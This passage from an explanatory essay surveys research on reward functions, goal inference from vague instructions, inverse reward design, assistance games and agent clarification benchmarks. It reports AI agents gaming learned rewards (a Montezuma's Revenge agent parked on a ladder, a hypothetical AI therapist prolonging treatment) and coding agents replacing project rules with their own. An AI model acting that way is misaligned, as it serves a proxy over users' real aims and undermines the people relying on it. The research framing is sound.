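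To find out how common the problem is, they drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each set, an algorithm either found a suitable reward function or showed that none existed. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the proportion without one tended to rise as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what people want, but people can achieve many of their goals, such as having an enjoyable weekend, by behaving in very different ways.

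Another of their examples involves a state that the learner never reaches. Two policies that differ only in how they act in that state earn the same return, so no reward function can favour one over the other. But people sometimes care about what they would do in situations that never arise. A woman may want to be someone who would hand in a lost wallet, even if she never finds one.

### Five conditions on preferences

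In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals a Markov reward function can represent. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (whole sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles that lead to different histories. They proved that a Markov reward function can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, and they published a version of the proof that a computer can check. Four of the axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, and the fifth is about time.

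*Completeness* requires that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is not the same as having no view. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the apple if it comes with a penny. A judge torn between a just sentence and a merciful one may remain torn even if the just sentence becomes a day shorter, which suggests that she has no common scale for the two. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that the reward hypothesis cannot accommodate goals that involve incomparable values.

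*Transitivity* requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose a man takes the job with the shorter commute unless the other pays at least $2,000 more. He prefers $30,000 with a 10-minute commute to $31,500 with a 20-minute one, and prefers that to $33,000 with a 30-minute one. But he also prefers the $33,000 job to the $30,000 one, which violates transitivity. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, suggest that inconsistent choices can arise by chance, because people judge options from limited samples of experience. Chance can't explain this man's choices, because he follows a fixed rule.

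*Independence* requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. If they are indifferent between the two fruits, they should be indifferent between the coin tosses too. A mother with one sweet and two children may not mind which child gets it, but still prefer to toss a coin because she thinks that is fairer than handing it to one of them. The axiom rules out this preference, because it implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either.

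Bowling and colleagues show that limits on an average can also violate independence. Suppose someone wants to enjoy his evenings as much as possible while spending no more than $50 on average. A concert costs $80 and gives him 5 units of enjoyment, a meal costs $20 and gives him 2, and staying at home costs nothing and gives him none. He prefers the meal to the concert, because the concert exceeds his limit. But he prefers a coin toss between the concert and staying at home, which on average costs $40 and gives him 2.5 units, to a coin toss between the meal and staying at home, which gives him only 1.

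*Continuity* requires that if someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to them as the banana. This fails for anyone who gives one concern absolute priority. A father who says that no amount of money could justify any risk to his daughter's life has no break-even point. But his behaviour may suggest otherwise if he drives her across town to save a few dollars on shoes, since the drive puts her at some risk.

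If preferences satisfy these four axioms, we can give every history a number, its utility, that represents how good it is. The reward for the latest experience can then be the amount by which it changes the utility of the whole history:

reward = utility of the history now − utility of the history before

When we add these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty history. So four axioms are enough to guarantee a reward function that can depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues note that a learner with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

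The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is what allows the reward to depend only on the latest experience. It amounts to this formula:

worth of an experience followed by a future = reward for the experience + γ × worth of the future

The discount factor γ can vary with the experience but not with what follows it. An experience can therefore make later events matter less, but it can't reverse a person's preferences about them. Someone who wants their socks to match violates this axiom, because they prefer a red right sock after a red left one and a blue right sock after a blue left one. So does someone who would rather have fish than pasta for dinner unless they had fish for lunch.

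As with the socks, a wish to avoid risk can require a reward that takes the past into account. Suppose a freelancer earns either 0 or 1 in the first half of the year, by luck, and can then choose whether to earn 0 or 1 in the second half. If she cares enough about a predictable income, she will choose 1 after earning 0 and 0 after earning 1, so that her total is always 1.

People's preference for rising wages, even when they total less, is also hard to reconcile with the axiom. A constant discount factor between 0 and 1 can't produce this preference, because it never gives later rewards more weight than earlier ones. Bowling and colleagues' variable discount factor could account for some cases, but only by assuming that a large payment now makes everything afterwards matter less. A more natural explanation is that people compare each payment with the last one, and a theorist can represent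 this comparison by including the previous payment in the state.

Bowling and colleagues don't think irrational behaviour refutes the reward hypothesis, since people can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. That reply works for someone who buys chocolate while trying to lose weight, but less well for the mother with the sweet, because she isn't failing at some other goal when she tosses the coin.

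The reward could also consist of several numbers. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some reward of this kind can pick out any set of deterministic policies, meaning those without random choices. Two scores are enough for the socks. The first goes up by 1 for a red sock on the left foot and down by 1 for a red sock on the right, and the second does the reverse. A matching pair leaves both scores at zero, while an odd pair takes one of them to −1. The rule that neither score may end below zero therefore accepts both matching pairs and rejects both odd ones. Bowling and colleagues point out that gaining this flexibility means violating at least one axiom. Using several numbers also abandons the original form of the hypothesis, in which a single number is enough.

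### Putting the mind into the state

Many of these problems go away if the theorist adds something to the description of the situation, such as the left sock, what someone had for lunch or the fact that the mother tossed a coin. The same method works for people who choose their own goals. Suppose a woman can walk to any of 100 places in a town and make any of them her destination. Reaching her destination gives her a reward of 1, so the reward at the bakery might be 1 today and 0 tomorrow, and her reward function seems to change when she picks a new destination. But the theorist can define the state as her location and her destination together. Choosing a destination then becomes an action that changes part of the state, while the rule "1 for being at the destination" stays the same. Gershman, whose theory puts choosing goals and pursuing them on separate levels, agrees that such a description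 is always possible.

With only this rule, the woman could earn a reward of 1 at every step by making her current location her destination. To prevent that, the fixed rule has to include what makes some goals more worth choosing than others. In Gershman's theory, people choose goals that they expect to turn out better than predicted, so the state must also include their current predictions. The learner then has to estimate the value of states that contain its own estimates. This is a cumbersome way to describe someone deciding where to walk, though it isn't contradictory.

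Gershman gives two reasons for keeping the levels separate. First, with 100 locations and 100 possible destinations, the combined description has 10,000 states, but once the woman has chosen a destination, she needs to consider only the 100 locations. Second, the two levels explain why people persist with bad goals, whereas a single-level model would need an extra assumption, such as a penalty for switching goals.

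He also discusses decisions that change what a person finds rewarding, such as having a baby. Before the baby was born, a single fixed reward function would need to contain the value of everything the parent might come to care about. A theorist could fill in those values afterwards, but the parent couldn't have used them to make the decision.

If the state can include anything in a person's mind, every possible learner has a fixed reward function, and no experiment could produce a counterexample. The claim is testable only if the theorist specifies beforehand what the state contains. If it contains only what is on the screen, for example, the goal-fractal experiments show the claim is false.

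### How a goal divides up experience

So far we have taken the states as given and asked which rewards to attach to them. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that a person's goal determines both which situations the person tells apart and which ones they want.

Their example is a walk to a nearby park, with six routes. If you only want to get there, all six are equally good and you can treat them as one. If you also want a coffee on the way, you have to distinguish the routes that pass your favourite café from those that don't. The goal of getting coffee both divides the routes into two groups and makes one group better than the other. In standard reinforcement learning, by contrast, the designer specifies the states and the rewards separately.

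Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. A *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose, is a group of distributions ranked as equal. The agent learns by changing its policy to make the experiences in a desirable group more likely. The idea comes partly from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that people group different objects under one concept because the objects serve the same purpose. For example, someone who wants a drink may see several different objects as cups.

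One difficulty is that people often have to distinguish between equally good experiences. Two routes to the park may be equally pleasant, but a walker has to know which one she is on to tell whether to turn left at the church. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in a longer version of *States as goal-directed concepts*, acknowledge that grouping equally good experiences together loses information and may lead to worse decisions. The 2025 account predicts that the brain keeps representing such differences at the level of sensation and movement. If so, telic states supplement ordinary states rather than replace them.

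The 2024 paper also applies the idea to rats that chose between two wells of sugar water, which differed in how much they delivered or how long the rat had to wait. The researchers described each rat's goal by three weights, for preferring larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand well, and found the values that best matched its behaviour. The rats gave more weight to large amounts and short delays than did simulated animals that chose at random. But a goal in this analysis is a weighted count of events, averaged over trials, and an ordinary reward function could assign the same weights. The study therefore doesn't show that telic states can explain anything that rewards can't.

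Amir and colleagues' stronger argument is that a complicated, specially designed reward function might express any goal but probably wouldn't explain why people pursue some of them. A musician may enjoy the way movements and sounds fit together over the course of a piece. We could assign a number to each moment of the performance, but we couldn't tell from the numbers that the musician enjoyed this pattern. The theory also doesn't yet explain where this preference came from, because it starts from the goal.

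### The form of a goal and its meaning

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals to sentences, which can differ in form but have the same meaning. In their account, a goal's meaning is a ranking of ways to behave, and a reward function is one way of expressing it. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking, and therefore the meaning, unchanged.

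The theorems about socks and axioms establish which rankings a reward function can express, so they concern what goals mean. But two goals with much the same meaning can differ in how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho compare aiming to eat out less with aiming to cook at home more. The second is easier to plan for, because you can start by thinking of one dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid. The two goals aren't quite equivalent, since someone could eat out less without cooking, but the example shows why a person might prefer one way of stating a goal to another.

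Putting a goal in a different form can also change its meaning by accident. Suppose a woman training for a marathon gives herself a point for every minute she takes off the previous day's time. If she alternates between running five minutes slower and five minutes faster, she earns five points every two days without improving. If she also loses a point for every minute she slows down, alternating earns her nothing. Abel and Ho relate this to a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and colleagues, which shows what form intermediate rewards must take to guarantee that they don't change the best behaviour.

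The form of a goal also seems to affect how well people learn. In Molinaro and Collins's experiment, people found simple rules for success easier to learn from than complicated ones, even though a table of rewards would list four figures worth 1 and four worth 0 under either kind of rule.

In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) criticise the practice of turning every goal directly into a reward function. In their talk slides, *Goals in RL*, they list four things a good representation of goals should do: cope with abstract goals, cope with goals that extend over time, allow people to combine goals, and connect goals to what the agent perceives.

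They say that rewards combine "mathematically, not semantically". Suppose finishing a marathon is worth 10 and getting injured is worth −5. Adding the two makes finishing with an injury worth 5, which is better than the 0 for staying at home. But someone who wants to finish the marathon *without* getting injured would count finishing with an injury as a failure. We could write a new reward function that gives 1 for finishing uninjured and 0 otherwise, but we wouldn't get it by adding the original two.

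Adding isn't the only way to combine rewards, though. Abel and Ho describe work by Tasse and colleagues showing that, under a few assumptions, rewards can support the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". If one reward is 1 for finishing and another is 1 for being uninjured, taking the lower of the two gives 1 only to someone who achieves both. The objection is therefore to the usual practice of adding rewards, not to using numbers.

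Davidson and Gureckis suggest that goals may be better written as programs, like those Davidson and colleagues used to record invented games. Such a program is still a reward function, but it keeps the parts of the goal separate, so someone can replace the ball with a block, or add a condition about where the player stands, without working out a new set of numbers. The slides leave open whether programs can describe goals across a wide range of environments.

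The difference would matter for the man in the car park if the supermarket added three more spaces. A table of rewards that reproduced everything he had done so far would have no entries for the new ones. He should go back and use them if his goal was to park in every space, but not if it was to complete a list he had drawn up at the start.

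## How an agent can derive a goal from a vague instruction

An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an AI agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's records show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation has been lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses this example to argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence about what a person wants, not as the objective itself.

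Such gaps seem to be common. The researchers analysed 100 real conversations between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Users added many of these requirements in later messages, and an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful ones from the project.

Writing a reward function wouldn't have helped the shop owner, because someone who doesn't know about the lost confirmations would leave double charges out of that too. The agent has to apply Bayes' rule to goals, as a player does in an unfamiliar game, but it also has the person's words and behaviour as clues. Researchers have developed several ways to do this.

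### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning turns the usual problem around, starting from behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the person behaves optimally. Their algorithms need a model of how each action changes the situation, and either the person's whole policy or some recorded examples of it. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of teaching slides, derives the condition that a candidate reward function has to meet in every state:

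expected value after the person's action ≥ expected value after any other action

The values depend on the candidate reward function and assume that the person follows the same policy from then on.

Suppose a woman walks to work along the river every morning instead of through the market. Her choice could be explained by a reward for being near the river, a reward for reaching work if the river path is quicker, or a penalty for crowds. A reward of zero for everything also fits her behaviour, and would fit any other, because every route then earns zero. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but a wide margin is only a convenient tie-breaker and not evidence of what the woman wants.

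Watching her for another year wouldn't help if she did the same thing every day. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about someone's optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. They show that other evidence can help, such as the same person's behaviour in sufficiently different environments. If roadworks made the river path the slower route and the woman still took it, she probably wasn't choosing it for speed.

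Assuming optimal behaviour can also lead to wrong inferences about what a person wants. If the woman takes the river path only because she has never heard of a shorter one, the method will infer that she likes rivers.

### Mistaking means for ends

People's choices reflect both what they want and their beliefs about how to get it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them more, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

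The difference between an end and a means corresponds to the difference between reward and value. For a health-conscious Alice, eating vegetables has a low reward but a high value, because of what it leads to. A common way of learning rewards ignores this distinction. A person compares two short clips of behaviour, A and B, and the learning program assumes:

chance of choosing A = σ(rewards in A − rewards in B)

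Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%. But someone who watches a clip also thinks about what will happen after it ends. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest a more realistic formula:

chance of choosing A = σ(rewards in A + value at the end of A − rewards in B − value at the end of B)

If people choose by the second formula but the program assumes the first, it will mistake future rewards for present ones. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the program learns the value function and treats it as the reward.

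Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example that rewarding an agent for useful steps can be disastrous. Suppose an agent waits 98 steps for an opportunity, spends one step on an unpleasant preparation with a reward of −1, and then reaches a goal worth 20, after which the wait begins again. Over a cycle of 100 steps it earns 19, or 0.19 per step. If the learned reward function instead gives the preparation +1, the agent's best choice changes. Under that function, the full cycle earns 21, or 0.21 per step, but staying in the preparation state earns 1 per step. The agent will stay there for ever, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the worst possible result.

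Something similar happened in an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The function gave it a high reward for being on the ladder, presumably because people had preferred clips in which it got closer to the key.

Marklund and colleagues think the danger is greatest when the agent can rarely reach the real goal but can easily return to a step on the way. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment may begin with the patient resisting the urge to wash their hands for a minute, then for longer. A program that had learned to value these short successes could repeat them indefinitely instead of curing the patient, since a cured patient would need no more sessions.

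The main proof covers only the three-state example, and the therapist is hypothetical. Learning from value can be safe in theory, because a program can reward each action according to how it compares with the best available one without changing the best behaviour. In tests, however, agents that learned only an approximation of this reward did poorly.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that even when a person writes down a reward function, an agent should treat it as evidence of what that person wants and interpret it in light of the setting they wrote it for.

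In one example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target across dirt paths and lawns. She rewards it for arriving quickly and penalises driving on grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function includes no penalty for it. A robot that took the function literally would drive through lava if that was the shortest way.

Their method needs the stated reward function, a model of the setting the designer had in mind, a model of how the robot would behave there, and a list of reward functions she might have meant, each with a prior probability. It assumes that designers tend to choose functions that produce good results in the setting they are thinking of:

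P(stated function | true function) ∝ exp(β × true reward that the stated function produces in the designer's setting)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing a function to state. At β = 0 her choice is random and gives no evidence about the true function. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true function. An exact calculation would require working out how the robot would behave under every function the designer could have stated, so the researchers use approximations.

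Suppose the robot initially thinks crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. These values make no difference where there is no lava, so the engineer would have been equally likely to write her function in all three cases. The probabilities therefore stay equal, and the robot remains uncertain about how bad lava is.

This uncertainty is useful only if the robot acts on it. Suppose the route through the lava saves three steps, each with a reward of −1. On average lava is worth 0, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would take the shortcut, for an expected gain of 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot plan for the worst of the likely reward functions. Under that function lava is worth −10, so the shortcut is worth 3 − 10 = −7, and the robot goes around.

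In simulations, robots that used this method entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward function literally. They also did better when they had no lava detector and had to rely on raw sensor readings. The advantage shrank when the readings first went through a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets, because it sometimes mistook lava for a target.

The same caution makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The method can't find a good reward function if the candidates include neither the true one nor a reasonable approximation. It also assumes that designers make random mistakes, but many real designers may overlook the same thing. The researchers used simulated designers, so their experiments don't show how well the formula describes people.

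Instead of avoiding everything unfamiliar, an agent can ask the designer about it. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), a program asks the designer to compare reward functions and chooses the comparisons that would reveal the most. The program did substantially better in new environments than the original method, which learns from a single stated function.

### Assistance games

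In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person act and infers their reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with this approach. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the reward function it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. Second, doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee should explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, and the robot should be able to ask what a button does.

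They therefore describe the situation as a game for two players, a person and a robot, who both receive the person's reward. Only the person knows the goal, written θ (theta). The inputs are the possible states, the actions available to each player, the effects of those actions, the possible goals and a prior probability for each. Together, the players try to maximise:

expected sum of γᵗ × R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ)

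The letter t counts the steps and γ is the usual discount rate. The robot always aims to maximise the person's reward, but its estimate of what that involves changes as it learns.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach. In one example, a person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot that saw this and assumed the person was working efficiently would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. If it considered all values equally likely at first, its average estimate would now be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9.

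If the person makes one of each instead, they get 1.00, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second.

A robot can learn even more if it assumes the person is trying to communicate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates this with a person and a robot who take turns building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already in place. One possible shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.2.

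Suppose the person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring it calculates that this move is certain if they want the first shape and has a probability of 0.5 if they want the second. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first shape from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33. The second shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and builds that one. It would also have built the second shape if the person had started with the top, so someone who wants the first shape can't get it whichever move they make.

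A more sophisticated robot infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have put their block on top, since that would have left no doubt. It concludes that a block at the side means the first shape, and adds its own block there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning produces the best possible teamwork when the person has a distinct signal for every goal and loses nothing by using it.

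They tested it only in the simple block-building example. Some researchers have also doubted whether such robots are useful, because a person may not be trying to send a signal. If someone who wanted the second shape put a block at the side without thinking, the sophisticated robot would build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that people can at least change their robot's conclusion.

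Larger assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold about the person's goal. Earlier studies typically considered about ten possible goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the approach to a *Minecraft*-like building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient methods for repeated games that eventually earn at least about 63% of the best possible reward. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

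A more basic limitation is that the person has to know θ, and θ can't change. The owner of the online shop didn't know what the payment system had to do. Children who make up a game as they play it, and people who come to care about something new, don't have a fixed θ for a robot to discover. A theorist could define θ as what the person would want after learning all the relevant facts, but then the person wouldn't know θ, and the robot couldn't learn it just by asking.

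### When a question is worth asking

If the person does know the answer, an agent has to decide whether to ask or act on its best guess. Suppose a right guess earns 10, a wrong one costs 20 and a question costs 2 in time and annoyance. An agent that is 70% confident can expect this from acting:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the answer settles the matter, asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent should ask. At a confidence of p, acting is better only if:

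10p − 20(1 − p) > 8

So p must be above 28/30, or about 93%. A wrong guess gives the agent 30 less reward than a right one, so a question that reduces the reward by 2 is worth asking whenever the chance of a mistake is more than 2 in 30.

The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. If the user can easily undo a mistake, so that its harm is only 1, the agent should act once it is more than about 82% confident. In such cases it may do better to state its assumption and carry on, because the user can correct it without answering a question first. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which examines AI research agents, distinguishes stating an assumption from asking and from failing to notice that anything is missing.

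A question is also worth less if the answer doesn't settle the matter. If it would raise the agent's confidence only from 70% to 75%, acting afterwards would be worth 2.5. Subtracting 2 for asking the question leaves 0.5, less than the 1 the agent could expect without asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that in programming tasks, users can more easily answer questions about behaviour they can observe than about a program's internal state. Extra questions wasted users' effort, and the agent had to deal with irrelevant answers, which offset any useful information it gained.

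Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself. If checking the shop's payment records carries a penalty of 1 and settles the matter, checking is worth 9, more than asking or guessing. It may also be the only option that works, because the owner would probably have said the program should try the payment again.

These calculations assume that the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is 95% sure but right only 70% of the time will act when it should ask. And if the agent hasn't noticed a gap in the instruction, it won't do the calculation.

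### Tests with a person's unclear request

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) compares people and language models on the Instruction Inference task. In this test, a character in a grid of locked doors wants a gem and asks a helper for something. For example, the character walks up to a red door and asks for the red key. The gem is behind both that door and a yellow one, so a good helper brings both keys. In 12 of the test's 20 scenarios, the request is incomplete or ambiguous.

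The 52 human participants, all students, identified the character's goal 80% of the time. With nearly the same information, OpenAI's GPT-4o managed 50%, DeepSeek-R1 60% and Google's small Gemma-3-27B only 5%. When the researchers added some rules and seven worked examples with explanations, the scores rose to 85%, 80% and 30% respectively. The two stronger models therefore matched people only when they had more help than people got. There were 20 scenarios, so a single answer changes a model's score by five percentage points, and small differences mean little.

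People found some requests hard to interpret. In one scenario, the character asked for "the red key" when there were two red keys, one of them locked behind a blue door. The character was heading for a blue key, which suggested that the helper should fetch the red key within reach. Only 56% of participants identified the goal.

These models are old by 2026 standards, and each scenario in this test has only a single request and a few moves. Recent tests use longer tasks, in which an agent has to discover what is missing while it works.

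### Tests in programming and office work

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks like the one with the payment system, 40 in software and 24 in research. Each has five requirements. The simulated user's first instruction covers at most two of them, and none in 39% of the tasks. The agent can find all the missing requirements by reading files or running experiments. It can also ask the user questions, but the user doesn't know everything the task requires.

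The table shows how often three of the models met all five requirements. Models that had to follow the instruction literally didn't look for anything beyond it.

| Model | Complete instruction | Partial instruction, taken literally | Partial instruction, treated as evidence | After up to four attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64% | 3% | 11% | 30% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75% | 3% | 22% | 59% |
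| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81% | 11% | 28% | 63% |

Treating the instruction as evidence helped every strong model, but they all still did far worse than with complete instructions. These results count an agent as failing even if it meets four requirements out of five. On average, GPT-5.6-Sol met 49% of the individual requirements with the partial instruction and 89% with the complete one. Making an agent write a plan before starting didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested this way. Agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

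The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts. In 72 of them, the main problem was how the agent handled evidence. In 25 cases, it replaced a rule in the project's documents with one of its own, and in 21, it ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it. Models did worse on the research tasks, perhaps because a program that charges a customer twice produces a visible error, while a badly chosen control group does not.

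In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of gaps in instructions. They took 48 command-line and office-style tasks and made the goal, context or rules either ambiguous or missing. For instance, an agent might be given a file's name but not told that the user wants its line count. They tested five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task without breaking any of its rules.

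| Instruction | Finished the task | Followed the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success if users had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
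| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing. When the rules were missing, they finished as often as ever but broke a rule every time. The design partly explains this second result, since nobody can be sure of following a rule they haven't heard of, and a careful human assistant might have broken some of these rules too. But the result still shows why an agent's failure to ask can go unnoticed, since a missing rule doesn't stop the agent from finishing the work.

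Of the five models, GPT-5.6-Sol and its smaller relative GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest success rates when instructions were complete, but the lowest on average when something was ambiguous or missing.

### How often agents ask, and whether it helps

The agents in *AM-Bench* rarely asked for information. When the instruction was incomplete, they asked in only about 9% to 11% of runs with three of the harnesses, and in 27% with the fourth, NullClaw. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model, so a model's tendency to ask isn't a fixed trait.

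The last column of the table estimates how much these questions could have helped. Nobody answered the agents during the test, so Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent had asked something and replaced its result with the average for the same model, harness and task with a complete instruction. This assumes that the user would have supplied everything that was missing, and that the agent would then have worked as well as if it had known from the start. Under these assumptions, questions would have nearly tripled the success rate when the goal was missing but made little difference when the rules were missing.

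Another benchmark, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), measures whether coding agents ask the right questions. It calls a missing piece of information that an agent needs a blocker. Its score combines precision, the share of an agent's questions that are useful, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent asks about:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asked 50 questions to find all five blockers would have a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.18. One that asked five questions and found four blockers would score 0.8. Ordinary benchmarks check only the finished work, so an agent that makes a lucky guess gets the same credit as one that asks a careful question.

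Some agents in *HiL-Bench* confidently held false beliefs and never noticed that they were missing information. Others recognised that they were uncertain but made mistakes anyway, and some asked broad, imprecise questions. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the score helped a medium-sized model ask better questions and complete more tasks, including in kinds of work it hadn't trained on. On a different benchmark, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time.

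The reward in *HiL-Bench* is a stand-in for what users want, so it could lead to the mistake that Marklund and colleagues describe. A good question is a means to a good result, but an agent rewarded for asking might learn to value questions for their own sake. The penalty for useless questions reduces this risk, and the rise in completed tasks suggests that any such mistake didn't spoil the training.

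The coding and office tests used simulated users or none. Neither Liu's nor Huang's group tested the GPT-6 models OpenAI released in autumn 2026. Newer models may do better, but Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra struggles to tell what its user wanted, which suggests the problem remains.

### Why people cope with vague instructions

People often give each other vague instructions, and these usually work. A new employee at the online shop would know that customers hate paying twice, that the owner would get the blame, and that a colleague could explain how the payments work. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers leave things out because they expect listeners to cooperate and fill them in. In the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) add that concerns such as trust, reputation and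 the risk of exclusion influence how people understand each other. They leave open whether an AI system would need something equivalent.

The models probably didn't fail for lack of general knowledge. They have read far more about payment systems than most shop owners, and the missing requirements were in files the models could open. A new employee might also have added the retry module without checking the records. Liu and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people, so we don't know whether people would do better, or by how much.

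AI agents can take corrections, though people may seem easier to correct. If someone brings the wrong key, a word or a glance may be enough. In the same collection, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe a program that introduces students on an online course to others with similar interests. If a student writes that she was born in Seoul and now works in Atlanta, the program may record Seoul as her current home. When she points out the mistake, the program finds the step that went wrong, corrects the record and explains what it did.

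Corrections worked less well in Liu and colleagues' tasks. When the simulated user complained about a problem, the strongest models fixed it on the next attempt 45% of the time and on the attempt after that another 15%. In the other 40% of cases, they fixed it on neither attempt, although they could usually meet the requirement when the instruction spelled it out. Most often they fixed only the case in the complaint, such as one customer's double charge, and missed the rule behind it.

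A misunderstanding is also easy to correct only if someone catches it early. An employee who misunderstands a request may spend a morning on the wrong task before a colleague notices. In that time, a program can make the same mistake with thousands of payments, and its owner will have just as much to apologize for even if the instruction was vague.

The comparison with employees is also imperfect because an employee has goals of their own, and a vague instruction gives them room to pursue those instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that economists study this conflict of interest between employers and employees, whereas the robot in an assistance game has no interests apart from the person's. Its mistakes come entirely from not knowing what the person wants. This makes the problem easier in theory, but a real agent shares the person's interests only if its developers have succeeded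 in giving it that aim.

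## Agents that set their own goals and judge their own success

An agent that has worked out or invented a goal still needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded. Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, so a goal like "grow a plant" or "give sound medical advice" needs a success test, a procedure that turns what happened into a score. Researchers can write a check for a particular outcome, or have a language model either write a scoring program or grade the result against a list of criteria.

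### Checking for the goal state

The simplest success test is a goal-conditioned reward, which takes the current state and the goal and returns 1 if the state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. If a robot arm has to move a block to the left-hand tray, a program compares the block's position with the tray's and returns 1 if the block is there. It returns 0 for the same position if the goal is the right-hand tray, much as the same fractal could count as a success or a failure in McDougle and colleagues' experiment.

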